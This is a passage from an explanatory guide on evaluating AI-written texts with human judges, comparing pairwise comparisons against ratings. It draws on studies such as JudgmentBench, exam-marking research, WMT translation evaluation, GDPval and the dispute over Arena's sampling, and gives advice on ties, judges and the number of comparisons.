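Here κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the texts' range of quality grows relative to the noise. Comparisons are therefore less useful when many pairs are one-sided.

If there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, the better format depends on the noise in each format and on how widely the texts differ. The number of texts and the number of judgements do not affect the choice, because both formats share the factor *d*/*n*. But the theorem gives no usable threshold, since the upper limit for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower one. The later *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the rule in the same terms and also leaves a range of noise levels in which neither format is proved better.

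Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. They ran a similar test on their own data, repeatedly drawing five participants from each format and fitting the model for that format. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For spelling mistakes, where the error rates had been close, ratings did slightly better, with 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons gave the more accurate rank order in all three tasks they analysed this way, so an evaluator who needs only an order has more reason to use them.

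Even when judges use a scale in unknown ways, their scores can contain useful information beyond the order in which each judge placed the texts. Wang and Shah (2018) proved this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, refuting some researchers' stronger claim for comparisons, that only the order is useful in such cases. In their simplest case, two reviewers each receive one of two papers at random. Neither has seen both papers, so there is no ranking to use, and an evaluator who ignores the scores can only toss a coin.

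Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.8 and the worse one scores 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7, so the worse paper has the higher score. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time.

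But the gap is 0.7 when the scores are right and only 0.4 when they are wrong. Whenever one of the two assignments is misleading, it has the smaller gap, because the difference in quality then offsets the difference in leniency instead of adding to it. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap. With one of the formulas they suggest, the rule is right 53% of the time in this example.

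That gain is small, and Wang and Shah proved that only a rule with a random element can guarantee one. The result assumes that each reviewer's scores put the papers in the same order as the reviewer's own ranking would. They limit it to careful work such as peer review, since people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings. Scores from judges who never saw the same texts therefore provide some evidence, but it is weak.

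### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers with pairs

JudgmentBench tested both formats on long, professional, model-written texts. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 respond to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Each prompt specified a single level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six qualities, such as precision and nuance. The responses therefore had an intended order that did not depend on either method of judging.

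The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between methods from task to task, scoring three responses with a rubric for one task, then making a forced choice within each of the three possible pairs of responses for the next. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

The lawyers chose the response of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. It received the higher rubric score in 54.2% of pairs, counting a tie as half. The researchers also pooled all the judgements on each task and correlated the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. The correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average expected by chance. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

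The methods differ by about 13 percentage points on the first measure and by much more on the second, mainly because the second pools judgements. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 choices on average. If each choice has a 66.9% chance of being right and the choices are independent, a majority of the 17 will be right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right only 64% of the time. The real results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and pooled rubric scores doing so on 53% to 60%.

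The rank correlation then exaggerates the difference because it covers only three levels. Without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. An evaluator who plans to collect one choice per pair should expect accuracy nearer to 67% than to the near-perfect order that 0.908 suggests.

The rubrics did badly because the individual criteria often failed to separate the responses. About three-quarters of the time, responses of different levels earned equal points on a criterion. Differences in harshness between lawyers cannot explain the result, since the same lawyer scored all three responses. The scores were not bunched at the top of the scale, and removing the penalties for faults made little difference. Adding lawyers would not fix the problem, because the average score would settle on whatever earns points under the rubric,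 which may differ from the quality the researchers had varied.

The rubrics were checklists written for each task, and nobody asked the lawyers for a simple overall rating. JudgmentBench therefore shows that choosing beat these checklists, but not whether it would also have beaten a quick score from 1 to 7.

The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because the better response was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons, each based on a pair that the lawyer had judged before. The excellent response was unchanged, but the model had regenerated the weaker one to make it the longer of the two, by roughly the same number of words as the original gap. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

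To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that length had helped the excellent response before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards. If *L* is the contribution of length and *Q* that of everything else:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703

0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The remaining share, about 34%, is estimated imprecisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%.

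We cannot attribute the whole 66% to bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what matters, and regenerating a response may change more than its length. Still, the model implies that the excellent response would win about 57% of comparisons if length were balanced. That is slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the rubric figure covers all the pairs and is not corrected for length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may also come from lawyers favouring the longer text as a shortcut.

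Eight language models also judged the responses in both formats, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended response in 89.0% of pairs but gave it the higher rubric score in 46.5%. The figures were 59.9% and 42.7% for GPT-5.4, and 70.2% and 44.9% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor rubric result. On average, it awarded excellent responses more for their good points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9). When the researchers ignored deductions, it scored the excellent responses above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

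A grader that always picked the longer response would be right 99.3% of the time in this test, so high accuracy does not prove good legal judgement. The rank correlation between the models' order and the lawyers' order is a more useful measure. Comparisons did better here too, averaging 0.375 against 0.200 for ratings with GPT-5.4, and 0.611 against 0.242 with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Examiners with short mark schemes

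Research on exam essays comes closer to testing comparisons against quick ratings. Benton and Gallacher found that their artificial comparisons worked as well as real ones. They concluded that any advantage of comparative judgement over traditional marking comes from the number of judgements per essay and the statistical model that combines them. Marks also predicted pupils' other results better when several examiners marked each essay, and better still after statistical scaling.

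The success of the artificial comparisons appears to contradict the Mechanical Turk experiments, in which comparisons derived from numbers had more errors than direct ones. The most likely explanation is that examiners mark essays for a living and share a mark scheme, whereas the online participants had to put numbers on things like distances and musical pitches, which few people ever do.

If the number of judgements is what matters, the efficient format is the one that buys the most information per hour. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with 15 experienced examiners and 450 English essays from a national exam for 16-year-olds. They divided the essays into three sets of 150 with matching distributions of marks, and used a different method for each set:

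- In pairwise judgement, examiners made forced choices between two essays.
- In rank ordering, they sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst.
- In "levels-only" marking, they gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark within the level.

The baseline was the original exam marking, in which one examiner applied a detailed mark scheme. To see how meaningful the results were, the researchers correlated them with the same pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam paper.

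| Method | Judgements per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours for 150 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 | 22 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 23 |
| Pairs | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 18 |
| Pairs | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 46 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 85 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 23 |
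| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 57 |

Three levels-only marks predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, in half the time. That is about 3.3 comparisons per mark, close to the 3.1 that Case V gives for judges whose ratings add no extra noise. The agreement may be partly luck, but it fits with trained examiners losing little by using numbers. They also gained little from the detailed mark scheme, since a single levels-only mark predicted about as well as a detailed one and took roughly a third of the time.

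Each method in the table was tested on different essays, and the three new methods did not differ significantly from each other in predictive value. The essays for rank ordering were also harder to predict from the start, since even their original marks had a correlation of 0.60. Walland and Benton calculated reliability differently for levels-only marking than for the two comparative methods, so its reliability figure cannot be compared with theirs. The hours exclude training, and levels-only marking probably needs more of it when judges are new to the scale. All these examiners had marked the same qualification in each of the three previous years, and few evaluators of model-written summaries will have comparable experience.

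The length of the rating form explains much of the difference between these results and those of JudgmentBench. The lawyers' rubric took two and a half times as long as a comparison, while a levels-only mark took 3.1 minutes, slightly less than the 3.7 minutes for a comparison. Comparisons can therefore be quicker than a long rubric without being quicker than a short scale.

### A study in which rating was far cheaper

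Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany found a much larger advantage for ratings in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, an undated manuscript that cites work from as late as 2025. They compared six methods on eight short texts, two each from GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base. Interviews and written comments collected opinions. The other four methods produced rankings, and five participants used each.

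One group rated the texts on a five-point scale, one answered whether each text met a criterion, and one made pairwise choices through *best–worst scaling*, in which a judge sees several texts at once and names the best and the worst. With four texts, naming A the best and D the worst settles five of the six pairs and leaves only B against C unknown. Popp and colleagues used the simplest scoring, which adds a point each time a text is named best and subtracts one each time it is named worst.

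The researchers then estimated how many participants each method would need to detect differences between the eight texts, and what those participants would cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per participant | Participants needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no agreement | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best–worst scaling | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairs | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

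Judging pairs took longest because each participant compared all 28 pairs on ten criteria, making 280 choices, while each rater gave 80 ratings. The individual choices were quicker, at about 13 seconds each compared with 20 seconds per rating. Comparative judgement studies normally avoid such long sessions by dividing a sample of the pairs among the judges.

The ten criteria, which were honesty, comprehensibility and four components of each, made the repetition worse. Participants struggled to tell some of them apart, such as readability and fluency. Three of the five people who judged pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming. Participants in the best–worst group complained less about repetition, but they answered for only two of the ten criteria, so their time is not directly comparable. They mainly struggled to decide which texts were best and worst.

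The estimated cost of pairs is 33 times that of ratings. Pairs take each participant 2.3 times as long, and the rest of the gap comes from the estimate that pairs would need 187 participants and ratings 13. Popp and colleagues based these participant numbers on effect sizes from groups of five, which are far too small to estimate an effect size well. They acknowledge that the groups were too small to compare the models meaningfully.

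The figure of 187 is also implausibly high for most purposes. If that many people judged every pair, each text would take part in 1,309 comparisons per criterion. Against equal opponents, the standard error would be about 0.06 logits, compared with 0.45 for the twenty comparisons common in essay research. The study is fair evidence that ratings take little work when one person can rate all the texts in half an hour, but its estimate of the work needed for pairs applies to a design with unusually many judgements.

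The order of the middle two models also varied by method. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under all four methods, but Luminous came second overall with pairwise comparisons, while Llama came second with the other three methods. With five participants per method, this difference could easily be chance.

The choice of texts adds to the doubt. From each model's 20 outputs, the researchers picked one of the best by reading them, and the worst by its low similarity to a reference answer. A model's rank therefore depended on two extreme examples. GPT-4 came first largely because its worse text was not very bad, even though other models wrote the top-rated texts. All four methods' rankings of the texts correlated strongly with similarity to the reference answer, which the researchers took as a sign of validity. But some of that correlation came from how they selected the texts, since they had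 used the same measure to choose the bad ones.

### Why translation research left ranking, and what came back

Machine translation researchers moved from comparisons to ratings and have since tested a mixture of the two. For years, the organisers of WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems, asked judges to rank several translations of a sentence, then extracted pairwise results from the rankings. In a 2016 trial, direct scores from 0 to 100 ordered the systems very similarly to the rankings, and the organisers switched to direct scores in 2017.

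Direct scores showed WMT's organisers roughly how good each system was, which a ranking could not do. The organisers could correct for harshness by standardising each judge's scores, and catch careless crowd workers by checking whether they gave lower scores to deliberately damaged translations. The number of judgements needed also grew with the number of systems rather than the number of pairs. WMT later adopted a more detailed method in which professional translators mark each error and its severity.

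*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* tested whether comparison could improve on that method. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better, with ties allowed. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers chose pairs of systems that were similar in quality.

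Such close pairs test agreement more fairly than easy ones. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that any two of their eight participants agreed on an average of 95% of comparisons between captioned images, while their ratings correlated at only 0.65. But most of the comparisons had an obvious answer, because the items in a pair often differed by two points or more on a five-point scale.

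For the similar translation systems, annotators agreed only slightly more when they chose between outputs than when they rated them. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
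| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Translators agreed most when they saw two translations together and still marked the errors in each. They also marked errors more consistently. When both translations contained the same error, translators working from Chinese marked it the same way 67% of the time, compared with 24% when they saw one translation at a time. For German the figures were 78% and 40%.

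Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less than the one-at-a-time method and still gave a stable ranking of the systems, but it was worse at detecting subtle differences. An evaluator can therefore get some of the benefit of comparison and keep ratings by showing judges two texts at once and asking for a score or a list of faults for each.

### When to use each format

Ratings are better when the judges already share a scale, as experienced examiners do, or when each judge can rate every text. They also suit sets with a wide range of quality, where many comparisons would have an obvious winner and add little information. They are hard to replace when someone needs to know whether a text is good enough or what is wrong with it. In that case, the scale should be short unless the evaluator needs to identify specific faults, because Walland and Benton's examiners gained little from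 a detailed scheme.

Comparisons are more attractive when there is no agreed scale and no time to train judges to use one, or when each judge will see only a few texts. They are also useful when the texts are so close in quality that most would receive the same rating. If the only alternative is a long checklist, comparisons will probably be faster, and JudgmentBench suggests they may also be more accurate. Best–worst scaling is worth considering when the texts are short enough for a judge to keep four in mind, but the Fraunhofer study is too small to show how well it works.

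Time matters as much as noise. Suppose that rating one of the forty summaries takes a minute and comparing two takes 40 seconds. An hour of judging then yields either 60 ratings (1.5 per summary) or 90 comparisons (4.5 per summary, because each involves two summaries). By the Case V calculation, 4.5 comparisons between equally good summaries are equivalent to about 1.4 noise-free ratings. The two formats therefore perform almost equally well, and even modest extra noise in the ratings would favour comparisons.

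A pilot can replace these guesses with measurements. The evaluator could take a few good summaries and make worse versions by adding factual errors or removing key points, keeping the lengths similar so that judges can't identify the better version by length. Some judges would rate the summaries and others would compare them, and the evaluator would time both groups. The better format recovers more of the known order per hour, rather than per judgement.

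## Planning the judging: the question, the judges and the pairs

An evaluator who has chosen comparisons over ratings still has to decide which texts to pair, what to ask about them, who should answer and how many answers to collect. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to fix later, because no statistical model can recover comparisons that nobody made or undo the effect of a hint that let judges know which system wrote a text.

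### What goes into a pair

Two summaries of the same report are easiest to compare, but putting all forty summaries on a single scale also requires comparisons across reports. Research on essays and exam answers suggests that judges can manage these. *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics*, a tutorial, cites one experiment in which judges compared essays on several topics as quickly and reliably as essays on a single topic. In another, judges compared answers to mathematics exams from as much as fifty years apart.

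Reliable judges can still be unfair, because a disordered report may lead to a poor summary however good the model is. All five models summarise the same eight reports, so they share this handicap, but it still lowers the scores of individual summaries. An evaluator who needs those scores should tell judges whether to make allowances for the source.

Language models also write a different summary each time they run, so the evaluator should fix a rule for choosing outputs, such as taking the first one, before anyone reads them. A second summary of the same report shows how much a model varies between runs. If the evaluator isn't studying that variation, a summary of a new report is usually more informative.

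### Hiding the author, the side and the style

Judges should not know which model wrote which text. On Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, the models' names appear only after the visitor has voted. Votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Even when the names are hidden, a chatbot may name itself in its answer, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions a filter for votes where this happened.

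Judges may also favour one side of the screen. If the left-hand text has an advantage of *b* logits, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

ln(odds that the left text wins) = *S*<sub>left</sub> − *S*<sub>right</sub> + *b*

If *b*, the advantage of being on the left, is 0.2 logits, the left-hand text wins 55% of comparisons between equally good texts. Software that always put the same model on the left would add 0.2 logits to that model's lead. Random placement spreads the advantage evenly between the models, and an analyst with a record of the placements can also estimate *b* and correct for it.

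Arena made this correction in May 2026 for battles it had inserted into ordinary chats with one model, because visitors favoured the answer on the left. It added a second correction because visitors also favoured models from the same maker as the one that had given the earlier answers in the conversation. Judges of the forty summaries might be similarly swayed if their practice examples all came from one of the five models.

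Length and formatting are harder to handle, because they can be part of a text's quality as well as a distraction from it. Arena leaves them unchanged in the texts and adjusts for them in its statistical model, a method it calls *style control*. An adjustment that works for one kind of text may not work for another. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied why style had different effects there. For the summaries, it is simpler to give every model the same word limit. If readers will see bullet points and headings, the judges should see them too.

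### One question or several

The tutorial recommends asking judges a short question in language they understand, without listing qualities to look for. For example, one translation study asked judges to "choose the best translated version". The reasoning is that each judge has a slightly different idea of good work, so a panel's combined choices cover more of what matters than a list would.

Some evidence suggests that judges use this freedom sensibly. Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot, in *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, cite a study of essays in which 93.5% of judges' comments concerned relevant features, such as the strength of the argument. The tutorial also reports that Kelly and colleagues argue that it is hard to know what judges consider, and that Thurstone meant his method for things people can assess almost instantly. The second objection is more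 worrying for long reports than for summaries, because a judge may remember little of the first report after reading the second.

A question can specify the purpose of a text without listing criteria. In the psychology experiment *Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts*, markers chose the better answer to a request to explain a *p*-value in as much detail as possible to someone who had never encountered one. Markers could infer much of what counted as better from the mention of a beginner and the request for detail. For the forty summaries, the question could be "Which summary would be more useful to a manager who has no time to read the report?"

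Asking judges to choose separately on accuracy, coverage and style would show why a summary won, but it would multiply the work. The Fraunhofer participants who judged pairs on ten criteria found the task tedious and could not always tell the criteria apart. An evaluator can learn much of the same by asking for a one-line reason on a sample of the comparisons. If a single factual error makes a summary unusable, a yes-or-no check of each summary is better than a comparison of accuracy. This takes forty checks and catches pairs in which both summaries are wrong.

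### Whether to allow ties

Some evaluations force judges to choose between two outputs, while others offer a range of answers. The judging screen in NVIDIA's evaluation software lets judges mark a strong or weak preference for either output, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or skip the pair.

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so Roger Davidson published an extension in 1970. If A is *d* logits ahead of B, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions:

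A wins : tie : B wins = *e*<sup>*d*/2</sup> : ν : *e*<sup>−*d*/2</sup>

ν measures how readily judges declare ties. When ν is 0, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When ν is 1, two equal texts tie a third of the time. If ν is 1 and text A is two logits ahead of text B, A wins 67% of comparisons, B wins 9% and 24% are ties. A wins 88% of the comparisons that aren't ties, as it would under Bradley–Terry.

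A common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win and fit the ordinary model. In this example, A would get 79% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 1.3 logits instead of 2. The shortcut keeps the order but shrinks the gaps between scores.

Forcing a choice can help or hurt, depending on how judges choose when they would rather declare a tie. Suppose two texts are equally good and judges would call a third of their comparisons ties. If ties are allowed, each judgement in Davidson's model adds 0.167 to the sum that determines the standard error. If the undecided judges have a faint but real preference, forcing them to express it raises this figure by 50%, to the usual 0.25. If they choose at random, forcing a choice lowers it by 33%, to 0.111.

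A pilot can show whether to allow ties or force a choice. The evaluator lets judges declare ties, then asks which text they would pick if they had to. If these picks agree with other judges' choices clearly more than half the time, forcing a choice is worthwhile.

A tie may also reflect the prompt rather than the texts. Two models may tie because both can name the capital of France, yet differ widely in ability on harder questions. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of arena-style votes on chatbot answers. The usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equal and move their ratings closer together. Leaving the ratings unchanged after draws made all four tested systems slightly better at predicting the outcomes of battles, by 1% to 3% in relative terms. Draws were about 1.4 times as common on very easy questions, and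 nearly as overrepresented on highly objective ones.

For the forty summaries, a reasonable default is a forced choice with random placement and a skip button for pairs in which a text fails to display. An evaluator who expects many ties should look for harder reports.

### Visitors who judge answers to their own prompts

Arena and GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, are near opposites in their choice of judges.

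Anyone can vote on Arena, and visitors type their own prompts. They know what they wanted from a prompt, which an outside judge would have to guess. They also keep supplying new prompts, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed list of questions. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor continues the same chat.

The operators have much less control over who votes and how carefully. Since September 2025, they have removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In November 2025, they added an Expert leaderboard that uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised reasoning. This selects difficult questions, but the people asking them may not be able to recognise a correct answer.

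A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as of October 2026, requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to involve only public models. Each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, though Arena makes adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of the policy, listed extra appearances for new or leading models as an example of these adjustments.

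Arena began as an academic project and is now a business that sells evaluations to companies, including some whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from these sales had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena also no longer relies on votes alone. Its leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure during real tasks, and in July the company added rankings by automated judges based on its users' preferences.

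### The dispute over Arena's sampling

The best-known criticism of Arena is that it treats model developers unequally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for a developer such as the non-profit Allen AI.

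Arena reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. But a model that rarely appears still gets fewer votes, so its score is less precise, and its developer receives less data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

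Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, just by luck. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but luck still inflates it.

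Their third complaint was that Arena had silently stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A withdrawn model is no longer compared with new models or tested on new prompts, which weakens the links that the Bradley–Terry model needs to place old and new models on one scale.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site, and the study began after they noticed that one of these models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this interest, and most of their evidence is counts that others can check.

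LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, welcoming some suggestions but listing what it considered factual errors. One was the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when LMArena's statistics put them at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about labels, because Singh and colleagues give 8.9% as the share of data for *fully open-source* models and count open-weight models separately. The two groups together have 38.6% of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure, and proprietary models still have most of it.

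The Decoder reported that the operators also disputed that submitting many versions automatically gives a company an advantage, and stressed that only the released model enters the rankings. But if that model's score still depends on the votes that led the company to choose it, the score still reflects the luck in those votes. Scoring the model on new votes would remove that luck. Arena has partly addressed this since September 2025 by marking the score of a model that it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

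In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and, from July, to release all votes behind the public leaderboard. Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them before the results are complete. An evaluator with forty summaries can avoid these problems by fixing the number of outputs per model in advance, showing each output equally often and reporting every score.

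### Professionals who compare work in their own field

In GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations and supplied their own solutions. Other professionals from the same occupation read each request and its background files, compared the model's solution with the human one, both unlabelled, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, a comparison took more than an hour on average.

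Every model gets the same tasks, so none benefits from easier prompts. Including a human solution also shows how the models compare with professionals. In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures count ties as successes, so they depend partly on how readily graders declare a tie.

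GDPval's human standard for each task is the work of one professional, who may have done worse than usual. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because the request and all the necessary files arrive together. Each comparison takes an hour, so GDPval can't collect nearly as many judgements as Arena.

### Four judges who ranked code reviews

A small team can combine real prompts with judges it has chosen itself. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, took 280 requests from a website where programmers ask strangers to review their code. For each request, they collected the three human reviews with the most votes and added one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Four judges, a mix of students and professional developers, ranked the four reviews from best to worst without ties. The software hid who wrote each review and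 shuffled the order.

Ranking made good use of the judges' time. A judge read each request once and ranked the outputs, which gave six pairwise results, so the 1,120 rankings contain 6,720. These are less informative than 6,720 separate comparisons, because a judge who misreads a request may get all six pairs wrong.

The judges ranked ChatGPT's reviews above the human ones, including those that the original askers had accepted as the best answer. The human reviews also served as a check on the judges. Among these reviews, the judges tended to favour the accepted answers and the ones with the most votes, as the website's users had.

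It is less clear what the judges were rewarding. Heumüller and Ortmeier told ChatGPT to write at most 200 words without numbered points and told the judges to ignore style, but ChatGPT's polished grammar could still reveal which reviews it wrote or sway the judges by itself. They propose having a language model polish the human reviews too, then testing whether judges can still tell human reviews from ChatGPT's. That would control for style better than an instruction to ignore it, if the polishing left the technical content unchanged.

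The length limits may also have favoured ChatGPT. To keep the reading manageable, the researchers used only cases in which the request and every review had at most 1,000 characters. This left 280 cases from a collection of almost 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and excluded long, detailed reviews, where human experts might have done best.

| | Arena | GDPval | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Any visitor | Professionals in the same occupation | Four students and developers |
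| Source of prompts | The judge | Other professionals | Users of a code-review website |
| What the model competes with | Another model | A professional's work | Three human reviews |
| Ties | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

### Experts or a crowd

Recruiting experts is slow. In the study that Thwaites and colleagues set out to replicate, 43 volunteers from the linguistic community took about three months to judge 50 essays by learners of English. The replication used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The researchers surveyed 400 people, dropped 10 whose answers suggested they were not paying attention, and took 40 judges from the rest.

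The crowd did nearly as well as the linguists. According to the tutorial, scale separation reliability was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.82 for the linguists, and both sets of scores correlated at 0.68 with the essays' existing grades. The crowd needed slightly more comparisons per essay, 28 against the linguists' 24.

The evaluator should ask whether a judge could notice the most serious faults from what is on the screen. Most fluent speakers can tell which of two learners writes better English, but far fewer can tell which of two contracts would hold up in court, and judges who cannot may still agree on the one that sounds more confident. For the forty summaries, careful non-specialists will probably be adequate judges if they have read the reports and the reports are not technical.

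### How many comparisons

The forty summaries make 780 possible pairs, but each summary does not need to meet all 39 others. If every summary appears in ten comparisons, each of which involves two summaries, the number of judgements is:

40 × 10 / 2 = 200

Guidelines often leave it unclear whether "comparisons per text" means the number of times each text appears or the total number of judgements divided by the number of texts. The second figure is half the first.

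In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 comparative judgement exercises in education, Verhavert and colleagues found that each text must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. For forty summaries, that means 200 to 280 judgements for 0.70 and 520 to 740 for 0.90, and the top of that second range is nearly all of the 780 possible pairs. According to the tutorial, a reliability of 0.80 takes around 20 appearances per text, or 400 judgements.

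Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 exercises from education and other fields. They recommend aiming for a reliability of at least 0.8 and conclude that "ten comparisons for every representation" (item being compared) are generally enough. Their paper counts comparisons both by how many each item appears in and by the total divided by the number of items, so this could mean either 200 or 400 judgements for the forty summaries.

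Kinnear and colleagues fitted a trend to 64 exercises without adaptive pairing. It predicts that increasing the number of appearances per text from ten to twenty raises reliability only from 0.83 to 0.85. But the number of appearances explains only 28% of the variation in reliability between exercises, so either prediction could be well off for a particular set of texts.

Much of the remaining variation probably comes from how different the texts are. The table below gives approximate reliabilities under the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs. The calculation treats the opponents' positions as known, so it slightly overestimates reliability.

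| Standard deviation of the texts' true quality | 10 appearances | 20 appearances | 30 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 1 logit | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 logits | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2 logits | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Ten appearances per text are enough for a mixed set of school essays but not for forty competent summaries by similar models. The evaluator can start with ten, check the spread of the scores, and collect more judgements if necessary.

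Extra comparisons help less when judges want different things. Kinnear and colleagues found three exercises with more than 100 appearances per item and a reliability below 0.8. In all three, members of the public compared food: coffee, ice cream and pizza.

Kinnear and colleagues found that the number of judges had no clear effect on reliability after they allowed for the numbers of texts and comparisons. A very small panel is still risky, because its members' tastes may not be typical. The researchers cite earlier advice to use at least ten judges. Their median exercise had 22 judges, 40 texts and 42 judgements per judge.

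### Which pairs

Software that draws pairs completely at random shows some texts more often than others. With 200 judgements, each of the forty summaries appears ten times on average, but two or three would probably appear five times or fewer.

*Distributed* pairing, which the tutorial calls pseudo-random, avoids this. The software takes the text with the fewest comparisons so far and pairs it with a random partner. The markers in the sleep experiment used a version that needs no special software. The researchers made two copies of the list of answers, shuffled them and paired them off, so each marker saw every answer twice, in different pairs. Ten markers each judged their own set of 118 pairs, so every answer appeared 20 times.

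*Adaptive* pairing uses early results to match texts of similar quality. An even match adds 0.25 to the sum that determines the standard error, whereas a random pair adds about 0.15 on average if the standard deviation of the texts' quality is 1.5 logits. Perfect matching could therefore save about 40% of the judgements. In practice, the saving is smaller because the software has to estimate which texts are similar. Adaptive pairing also inflates the usual reliability statistic, so distributed pairing is safer when anyone needs to know how reliable the scores are.

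If the aim is to compare models, it is better to fix the pairs in advance, so that judges compare each model's summary of a report with every other model's summary of the same report.

### A budget for the forty summaries

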